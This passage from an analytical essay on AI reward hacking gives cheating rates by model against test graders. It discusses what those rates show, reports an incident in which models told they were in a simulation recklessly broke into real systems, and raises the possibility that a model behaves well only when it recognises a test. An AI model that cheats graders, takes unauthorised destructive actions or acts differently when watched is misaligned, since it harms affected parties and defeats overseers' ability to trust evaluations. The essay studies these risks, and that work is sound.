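| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The absolute rates depend on the scenarios and on where the testers draw the line between a clever shortcut and a cheat. The differences between models are more informative because all the models faced the same scenarios. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight.

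Such rates support one premise of the robustness arguments, that people write imperfect tests of success and the systems they train to succeed exploit the imperfections. This premise no longer depends on a thought experiment about an unlimited search.

The differences between models are some evidence against a stronger claim, that any sufficiently capable agent will exploit its grader. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are two of the most capable models available, and they cheated least. If being able to find flaws were enough to make an agent exploit them, these models should have been among those that cheated most. Turner's view that an agent's behaviour depends on what its training reinforced fits these results better.

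The low cheating rates could also have less reassuring explanations. A strong model can often do the task honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating, much like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker when honest work brought high reward. If this is the reason, the rates should rise again on tasks that the same models can barely do. Testers may also miss some of a strong model's cheating and count those runs as honest.

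An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious problem in one of them. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an overall rate of only 0.8%. Li and Teng's theorem describes a similar situation, in which the average error is small but the error in a rare environment is large. An agent that can choose how it approaches a task may be able to steer itself into the rare case.

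More testing reduces this uncertainty only slowly. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without cheating, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested. A far stronger system could find options that current models do not find and testers have not included, and the robustness arguments are about those options.

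### Tests that were real

The result of a test also depends on what the system believes about its situation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

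This failure is different from fooling a grader, and it also departs from the ideal. A Bayesian predictor that starts 99.9% sure it is in a simulation and then sees evidence a thousand times as likely in the real world as in a simulation should end up about 50% sure. Even strong confidence wouldn't have justified the attacks. Suppose a model is 99% sure its target is simulated, a successful attack on a simulated target is worth 1 unit, and attacking a real company does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units and the expected benefit is about 1, so the model should not attack. Matolcsi gave much the same advice about the oracle.

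The incidents came from models that were too ready to believe they were in a test. A system that could reliably tell tests from real use would avoid this mistake, but its test results would be harder to trust. It could behave well when it recognised a test and differently otherwise, and its measured cheating rate would still be close to zero.
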